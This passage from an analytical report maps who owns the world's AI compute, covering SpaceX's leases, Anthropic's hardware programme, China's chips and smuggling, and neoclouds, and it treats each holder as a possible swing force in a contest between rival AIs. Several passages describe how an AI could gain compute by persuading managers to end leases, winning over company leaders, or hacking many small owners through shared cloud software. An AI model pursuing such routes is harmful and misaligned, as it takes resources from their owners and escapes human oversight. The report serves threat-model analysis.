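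The arrangement with Anthropic has since grown. In its October filing, Anthropic described new and amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion and running into 2029. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, nearly two and a half times the June rate. Either company can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

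SpaceX has other tenants. Google's lease of 110,000 GPUs began in October 2026. The contract, signed in June, let Google leave if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, with a month's grace, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). From 2027 Google can also leave on 90 days' notice, though Musk said in late November that Google would like to rent more, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026). Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, pays SpaceX $150 million a month.

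The companies haven't published how many chips Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month will pay for, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's June lease cost about $2,400 a month for each H100e, and Google's lease costs about $3,300. At those prices, $3.1 billion would rent between 0.9 and 1.3 million H100e. SpaceX alone could then be supplying about as much compute as Anthropic used in total a year earlier.

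Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the total with Colossus 1 to about 2.1 million. Google and Reflection would take roughly 0.3 million of that. After subtracting Anthropic's share as well, SpaceXAI would have between 0.5 and 0.8 million left, about what it had in December 2025. SpaceX would have more than tripled its fleet in little over a year and rented out nearly all of the increase. The estimate assumes that prices stayed within this range and that SpaceX has no other large sites, so it could easily be off by a few hundred thousand H100e.

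SpaceX has come to depend on these tenants. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Musk warned SpaceX's engineers that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing AI.

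SpaceX is close to a textbook swing holder. From spring 2027 it could lawfully take about a million H100e from Anthropic and offer them to Google, or give them to its own laboratory. Google wants more compute, so SpaceX might not lose much rent. The notice period applies only to an orderly commercial exit. In an emergency, staff in Memphis could cut the power in minutes, and any legal dispute would come later.

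However, SpaceX also trains its own models, so one contender in a contest between rival AIs might be running on the part of the fleet that SpaceX had kept. That AI's simplest way to gain compute might be to persuade SpaceX's managers to end a lease. Anthropic and Google would then lose compute through a contract clause that SpaceX was entitled to use.

### Laboratories with hardware of their own

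Anthropic is trying to depend less on companies that compete with it. Its prospectus describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and places them in data centres that serve only Anthropic. The first site opened in 2026. Partners such as Fluidstack, a data-centre company, find the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic expects a growing share of its compute spending to go to this programme.

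Anthropic still rents most of its hardware, although people often describe it as buying its own. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

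Many of the chips at these sites will be TPUs. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of them, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports the amount as 3.5 GW, on top of 1 GW that Google Cloud was due to supply during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google's recent TPUs provide about 1,000 H100e per megawatt of IT power. On that basis, 3.5 GW would provide about 3.5 million H100e, three times what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and newer TPUs would probably provide more. Anthropic will get this capacity only if its business continues to do well.

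Broadcom supplies the chips and also leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for five years at a time. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports these terms from documents attached to the prospectus. Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of debt from outside investors for buying TPU systems. Broadcom would help to cover much of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Five companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT capacity, and Google has promised support if Fluidstack stops paying the rent on them.

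OpenAI has made less visible progress, partly because it has no public prospectus. It has agreed to use AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and is developing its own chip with Broadcom, but Epoch AI assumes that none of these reached significant scale in 2025. OpenAI's best-known sites belong to its Stargate programme. Only the campus at Abilene was operating when Epoch AI published its estimates in September 2026, and OpenAI still rents from Oracle there.

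The new arrangements weaken the landlords most in their ability to reassign the machines. At Project Rainier, Amazon controls the building and the chips, has its own AI products to run on them, and rents compute to Anthropic's rivals. It could turn the site over to a competitor once the software was ready. At an Anthropic Direct site, Fluidstack may run the building while Broadcom leases out the chips, and neither company has a frontier model of its own to run there. Both companies, and perhaps their lenders, would have to cooperate to reassign the machines.

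Fluidstack's staff could still shut the machines down fairly easily by cutting the power at a site they run, whoever owned the chips. People hoping to restrain an Anthropic model would therefore keep much of their ability to take compute away from it, but would find it harder to promise that compute to another AI. Anthropic's leaders would also have more say over the machines, which would bring the company closer to Google's position, because an AI that won them over would have fewer outsiders left to persuade.

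Anthropic's contracts suggest that it will go on renting most of its compute from other AI developers for some time. Rent for its Direct sites comes to $125.2 billion over five years, while it has promised at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. The contracts cover different periods, so the amounts don't show what share of the chips each supplier will provide in a given year.

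## China's share of the world's AI compute

The largest group of AI chips outside American control is in China. Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 18%, mostly because they count different things.

### Why the published shares differ

| What Epoch AI's data measure | China's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| H100e owned, end of 2025 | just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought |
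| Power of the chips owned | 11.5% | the same kind of ownership data, in gigawatts |
| H100e delivered since 2022 | about 10% | chips that went to China, whoever owns them |
| Number of chips | about 18% | every chip as one, however slow |

Epoch AI puts China's share at 5%, or a little over a million H100 equivalents. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

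The 11.5% comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's future. Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same work, so China's share looks about twice as large when measured in gigawatts as in H100e. Gigawatts are useful for planning power grids, but they overstate how much AI China's hardware can run.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 10% of the world's AI compute is located in China. Customs records can show where chips go because factories in Taiwan package almost all the advanced ones. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives China's share of the number of chips as 18%. This is much higher than its share of compute because export controls have left China with many slow models, such as the H20.

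The chips that the ownership figure omits would roughly account for the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100e, and the smaller Chinese makers had sold about 200,000. Adding both to the ownership figure of a little over a million gives about 2 million, or 10% of the world's 20 million. The match may be partly luck, since the two figures cover different periods.

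*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this equals roughly 800,000 H100s. A reader's comment on a ChinaTalk article cites a government speech giving a total of 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if officials used the same precision. The research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops, so officials may have changed what they count.

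### Horinger and the limits on Chinese hardware

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and the top of that range would be about 12% of Colossus 2.

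Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI started with satellite images. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building show roughly how much computing power it can hold. They left out one zone of the campus because it had few cooling towers. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Water vapour and moving fans suggested that three of the four were operating.

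They then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. From this they estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold by then, a plausible share for a flagship site.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. If all its chips are Blackwells, it has about four times as many chips, and each is about three and a half times as powerful. Horinger also gets less compute per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's current power use at 170 MW, or about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200.

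China has plenty of electricity, so it could make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but Huawei doesn't yet make enough. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips deliver less compute per gigabyte.

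Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't meet demand for its AI chips in China and has put off selling them abroad. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, which would be 8% of the size Colossus 2 is forecast to reach a year earlier.

### The compute that ownership figures leave out

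ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and machines abroad. The newsletter's total is 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world's sold stock:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
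| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Machines rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk calls the agreement surprising and is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude. The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable part, because the companies that sell the chips publish accounts.

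Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling would bring the total to about 3 million. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the two methods behind the figure of 660,000. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of these. Employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted about 141,000 H100e through a front company, and about 111,000 appear to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

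Epoch AI lowers this total to allow for false allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of the trade is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The result is about 530,000 H100e. The other method multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. The detection rate is close to guesswork, and it has a large effect on the final estimate.

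Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Supermicro case involved about $2.5 billion of hardware, or $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. The true number could be lower, because some of the servers may not have contained AI chips and two countries' trade records rarely match exactly.

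If this trade is as large as the gap suggests, Malaysian customs officers have stopped little of it. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seizure worth less than 0.5 per cent of the gap.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much larger figure, reporting that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. It bases this on the firm's own supply-chain data, in which far more chips leave the factories than data centres outside China have installed, and on public trade records. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

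At the H100's efficiency, 1.5 GW would power about 1 million H100e, or about 1.8 million at the GB200's. That is roughly 1.5 to 2.7 times Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year later. SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which would buy about 620,000 H100e at the Supermicro price. Adding these to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.3 million, which is within the range for 1.5 GW, so the two estimates are compatible. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers, and outsiders can't check the calculation.

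Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of chips bought legally. Many dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred at a time, which would scatter the chips among many buyers. Nvidia doesn't service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well they work in large clusters.

### Hong Kong and the machines abroad

About 600,000 Nvidia H200s are sitting unused in Hong Kong warehouses, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100e. By comparison, Huawei had sold a total of about 900,000 H100e of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026.

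In the six months to May 2026, the US Commerce Department cleared companies in China to buy 879,000 chips made by Nvidia or AMD, according to congressional records cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing is holding the sales back because it doesn't want the country's AI to depend on American hardware. It has let several large internet companies import about 10,000 H200s each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those must stay outside the mainland.

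Chinese demand is still strong. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in China, about three times the price a year before. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card did a quarter of an H100's work, that order would add more than 750,000 H100e.

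Chinese companies can also use chips located outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a million H100e abroad. It counts known projects, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and sites that Tencent and Alibaba use elsewhere in Southeast Asia, then adds an allowance for undiscovered rentals. That allowance makes rented compute the least certain part of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests about 670,000, if press reports are accurate.

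ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could train large models on these machines, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak, since a whole training run can take place at one foreign site. A reader suggests in a comment on the article that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

American regulators are trying to close this route. In November 2026 they began to require licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Crawford describes a further requirement for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia soon told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators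 with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If the rules hold, the million H100e abroad could shrink quickly.

### One holding or many

A stock of 2 or 3 million H100e would be a major force in a contest between rival AIs if a single bloc controlled it, but might have little influence if it were split among dozens of owners. In *Compute Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) predicted that China would keep about 12% of the world's compute until the end of 2027 and bring it together in something close to a single national AI effort. Dean also expected that by then, 90% of the compute China used would go to developing the most advanced AI.

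Ownership of China's AI compute has stayed divided so far. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order chips, negotiate import permits and rent machines abroad separately. Alibaba also designs chips and has sold about 470,000, but they are slow and total only 70,500 H100e. Huawei owns the hardware at Horinger, which probably serves many customers. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

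State sites are also scattered. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counts more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, and 856 organisations involved in the programme. Local governments approve many of the projects. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes 39 sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, whose planners hoped to use chips they could not legally import.

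Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of China's compute by owner. Epoch AI puts all mainland customers into one category, so it isn't clear whether ByteDance or Alibaba has more compute than, say, SpaceX keeps for its own models.

Beijing has nevertheless taken more control over what the companies can buy and how they use it. AsiaOne cites a report that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. The government is coordinating the companies by rationing the best chips, while they continue to compete with each other.

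Pooling the machines may also be getting easier. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a data-centre contractor's blog, describes a network that has linked computing sites in 40 cities since December 2025. Its operators claim that distant sites can work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, but there is little public evidence for this. A shared network also wouldn't by itself give the government control of the companies' chips. Dean's forecast still has a year left to come true, but the government would have to move much faster.

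### China as a swing holder

China's greatest advantage as a swing holder is that the data centres on its territory are outside US jurisdiction. An AI that had won the support of every American cloud company and the US government would still have no legal way to take over a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, more than a third of the total ChinaTalk gives, lacks this protection, and China could lose it in a crisis.

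That leaves chips worth about 2 million H100e delivered to the mainland by the end of 2025. If companies there installed chips at the same rate as everyone else, about 1.6 million H100e were running, close to OpenAI's 1.74 million and DeepMind's 1.58 million. Whichever of those two had gained China's support would have had roughly twice the other's compute. Two sites the size of Horinger would have made up the difference between OpenAI and DeepMind, so the support of a single large Chinese company might have been enough to put DeepMind ahead.

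China would matter much less in a contest involving a whole hyperscaler, since Google alone had 3.4 million H100e running, twice as much as all of mainland China. China's share of owned compute has also been falling, which suggests that it will become less able to break a tie unless it imports more chips or makes many more of its own.

Chinese compute would also be awkward for an outside AI to use. Nearly half of the mainland total comes from Chinese-made chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented. As with Amazon's Trainium chips, an AI built for Nvidia hardware would have to adapt its software first, though a very capable one might do that quickly. This incompatibility also offers some protection against intrusion, because an attack written for Nvidia systems might not work on Huawei's. The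 rest of the mainland's compute is mostly Nvidia hardware and lacks this protection.

China isn't neutral either, because its companies train their own leading models and some of their machines could already be within reach of a Chinese AI faction. Beijing might prefer to back that faction, or to keep all of China's compute out of the contest, rather than bargain with two American AIs.

If Beijing did want to bargain, the Hong Kong stockpile suggests it could stick to a decision that hurt its own companies. It has kept 600,000 powerful chips out of the mainland while those companies were paying triple the old price for them. But stopping chips at a border is much easier than getting competing companies to hand over machines they are already using. Letting the stockpile in would also be the quickest way for China to gain influence, because it would raise the mainland's compute by about 30%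 as soon as companies found power and space for the chips.

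## Neoclouds, ordinary companies and other small holders

The American hyperscalers, SpaceX and China together own about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to neoclouds (newer companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips), ordinary companies, universities and smaller AI developers. Most of these owners have no leading model of their own to favour, so their compute could be neutral in a contest between rival AIs, although many of their machines already run the contenders' models.

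### What is left after subtracting the large owners

Nobody has counted this compute directly. It has to be worked out by subtraction from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025:

| | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| All AI compute sold | 20.0 |
| Five hyperscalers | −14.2 |
| xAI's two Colossus sites | −0.55 |
| Official purchases by mainland Chinese customers | −1.1 |
| Remainder | about 4.15 |

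That is about a fifth of the world total. If these owners installed chips as quickly as everyone else, they had about 3.3 million H100e running, or 2.5 million if installation took two quarters.

Any error in the estimates of the large holdings carries over into the remainder. If the hyperscalers owned 5% more than Epoch AI estimates, the remainder would be 0.7 million smaller, a drop of about a sixth. Before Epoch AI corrected its double-counting of Oracle's chips in April 2026, the same subtraction would have given about 5 million.

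The remainder also includes chips that smugglers have since taken to China. Epoch AI assumes that these came mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, not from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Subtracting its median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips leaves about 3.5 million. Because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.9 million.

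### The owners

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud by far and the best documented, because it has to publish accounts. It reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW by December.

To turn that into compute, Epoch AI first worked out how much power each chip needed. In 2024, CoreWeave added 290 MW and 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them H100s or H200s, which comes to 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's chips in the same mix as other customers outside China. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025, equal to 781,000 H100e, or 852,000 H100e including chips that were waiting for power.

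Epoch AI's 90% interval for the running fleet is 758,000 to 805,000, which is unusually narrow for estimates of this kind. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

CoreWeave expected to have about 1.7 GW by the end of 2026. If all the added chips were Blackwells, its fleet would grow to about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI used a year earlier.

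Other neoclouds are much smaller than CoreWeave, which has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. It's unclear what the estimate measured, and CoreWeave had an interest in quoting a flattering comparison. If it measured compute, those 15 companies, which presumably include Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe, had less than 0.85 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. Their average would have been under 57,000, less than Huawei's site at Horinger.

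Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute that it can't assign to a named owner. After subtracting CoreWeave and smuggled chips, about 2.6 million H100e remain. If other neoclouds own half of that, neoclouds including CoreWeave hold about 2.2 million in total, and the other half of the remainder, about 1.3 million, belongs to other kinds of owners. Some neoclouds outside the United States are part of state-backed programmes.

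Tesla is one of the few ordinary companies to have published a figure for its compute. It told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025, mainly for self-driving cars. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, so Tesla's chips might be used to help SpaceX's Grok models in a contest with rival systems.

The shares held by universities and other companies are unknown. Fortune (2026) quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, including "air-gap data centers" among the company's customers outside the hyperscalers. An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, so it would be much harder for an AI elsewhere to break into.

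Smaller AI developers mostly rent their compute, so they matter mainly as users of other companies' machines. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists smaller developers among the likely users of the compute that the leading laboratories don't use, along with anyone running open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Other likely uses include robotics, biology, and image and sound generation.

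### Nvidia's sales in 2026

Sales by Nvidia show whether this group has kept up since the end of 2025. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026. A summary of the company's regulatory filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), gives the split as $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else. Nvidia's quarterly revenue table provides the earlier figures:

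| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers ($ billion) | Everyone else ($ billion) | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Buyers outside the hyperscalers lost ground through 2025 and then recovered quickly. Their purchases nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, while the hyperscalers' grew by 71%. Neoclouds probably account for most of the recovery. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that sales to AI cloud companies more than tripled in the year to April 2026. By Nvidia's figures at the time, sales to all buyers outside the hyperscalers rose by only 74%, so sales to industrial and other corporate buyers must have grown far more slowly.

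The split depends heavily on how Nvidia classifies its customers. Nvidia previously listed $28.5 billion of sales to customers other than hyperscalers for the quarter ending in January 2026, or 46% of the total. In its revised table, it moved $8.4 billion of that to the hyperscalers.

This revision also casts some doubt on the estimate of 4.15 million. In the revised table, hyperscalers made 64% of data-centre purchases from Nvidia in the year to January 2026, while Epoch AI's earlier assumptions imply about 57%. If both figures cover the same five companies, the revision would move roughly half a million H100e from the remainder to the hyperscalers. But the 64% may include other companies, because Nvidia (2026) defines the category as the public clouds and "the world's largest consumer internet companies".

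A 44% share of Nvidia's sales is probably a smaller share of the world's new compute, because Nvidia's revenue leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five hyperscalers had about 40% of Nvidia compute but only 29% of all AI compute. If the same ratio held for new purchases, 44% of Nvidia's sales would be about 32% of the compute bought in the October quarter. Some of that 32% went to AI developers such as SpaceX, so small holders' share was lower still.

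Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. SemiAnalysis estimates that they pay 5 to 10% less per server than neoclouds do. Epoch AI converts the discount into chips with this formula:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With h at about one half, a hyperscaler gets 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer. In the October quarter, everyone else accounted for 44% of the money, which would be about 42% of the chips after this adjustment.

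Growth outside the hyperscalers also depends partly on Nvidia's support. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has $32 billion of lease commitments directly with neoclouds. Nvidia's Colette Kress has said that the company will be "disciplined & selective" about such support in future. If Nvidia cut back, small neoclouds would find it harder to borrow, and more of the new chips would probably go to hyperscalers.

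### How much neocloud compute is independent

A neocloud's machines are neutral only if the companies renting them are neutral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all rent from CoreWeave, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. A neocloud can therefore own a chip that Microsoft rents and an AI developer uses.

Customers have probably reserved almost all the compute CoreWeave runs now, and nearly as much again that it has yet to build. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had a backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) of about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its revenue that quarter was $3.66 billion, so the backlog equals about nine years of sales at that rate. If CoreWeave earns the backlog evenly over five years, the usual length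 of such contracts, it will bring in about $26 billion a year, nearly twice the current rate.

CoreWeave's backlog doesn't show how much of its compute the contenders use. OpenAI almost certainly provided 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. If it used the same share of CoreWeave's December 2025 fleet, it was using about 160,000 H100e. That is about the size of OpenAI's estimated lead over DeepMind, so CoreWeave could have erased the lead by withdrawing those machines, or put DeepMind ahead by giving them to DeepMind.

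CoreWeave would struggle to afford such a move. It paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its revenue, and lost $709 million. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) describes the company's customers as becoming one of its main lenders. They advanced it $2.1 billion during the quarter, and it expects $9 billion in prepayments. If CoreWeave lost a large customer, it might not be able to pay its debts, whereas a hyperscaler could survive such a loss. CoreWeave's largest customers therefore have some influence over it, and an AI that controlled one of them might too.

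No public figure covers all neoclouds, so any estimate of their independence rests partly on assumption. Suppose they own 2.2 million H100e and lease half of it to frontier developers and hyperscalers. Subtracting that half from the 3.5 million that remains after excluding smuggled chips gives about 2.4 million H100e, or 12% of the world's sold stock. If they lease out three-quarters, the remainder is about 1.8 million, or 9%. Nvidia's revised classification could lower the share by another two or three percentage points.

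The independent part of the remainder was therefore probably closer to a tenth of the world's AI compute than a fifth. Even so, between 1.5 and 1.9 million H100e of it would have been running at the end of 2025, about as much as OpenAI used. But this compute belonged to many separate owners, whereas OpenAI's managers could decide what theirs was for.

### Scattered and concentrated compute

Dividing compute among many sites makes it much less useful for training a large model. During training, each chip works on part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. The chips must combine their results before starting the next step, and a full training run has many thousands of steps.

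For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of changes takes up about 2 terabytes if each number uses two bytes. Sending that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. A chip in one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks can exchange the same amount with its neighbours in little more than a second. If each step needs only a few seconds of calculation, chips at distant sites would spend most of their time waiting for data.

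Researchers have found ways to reduce the waiting, such as letting each site train alone for many steps before combining the results. These methods help most when each site is already large. They would do little for a university with a few dozen GPUs, because those chips wouldn't have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model and the working data that training needs for each parameter.

Running a finished model is much easier to divide. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold it. Each copy can work without contacting the others, or exchange short messages with them over an ordinary internet connection. A thousand such pairs of servers in a thousand buildings could run about as many copies as they could in one building.

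Small holders could therefore add a lot to an AI's workforce but little to its ability to train a successor. They could help more with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Scattered machines can make the attempts and send the results to a central cluster, which updates the model.

CoreWeave's compute is much more concentrated than that of most small holders, and CoreWeave has the newest hardware. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius among the first companies to run Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But the largest hyperscaler sites are still much larger than CoreWeave's. Stargate Abilene alone held about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, nearly two-thirds as much as CoreWeave's entire operating fleet three months earlier.

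Because this compute is scattered, an AI would have to persuade or hack hundreds of owners to gain control of as much as it could get at a hyperscaler by winning over a few managers. But if many small holders used the same cloud software, one security flaw could expose all of them, and small companies often have fewer staff to repair it. People trying to bargain with this compute would also need hundreds of owners to make the same promise and keep it.

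Consumer graphics cards are even more scattered. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts Nvidia's sales outside data centres at about $8.2 billion for the October quarter, including products other than gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card from 2022, cost about $1,600 at launch and does about a third as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. If all of that revenue had come from cards with the same price and speed, they would have added about 1.7 million H100e in one quarter.

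On paper, that is close to Google's TPU deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need more than 40 of them. If the cards were in different houses, slow home connections would make the model almost unusable. Gaming cards could run many copies of small models, which might be useful for simple tasks such as sending messages, but they are a poor substitute for data-centre chips for running the most capable models.

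## National programmes and the powers of governments over data centres

Governments own little of the world's AI compute, but their laws apply to nearly all of it. In a contest between rival AIs, a government could therefore do far more by ordering private owners to shut down, share or hand over their machines than by running its own.

### Compute that governments own

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the total performance of the largest AI systems in 2019 and about 15% by early 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the remaining systems had mixed ownership. These figures cover about 500 systems on which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected public data. Each system had chips suitable for training large models, all on one campus, and at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened.

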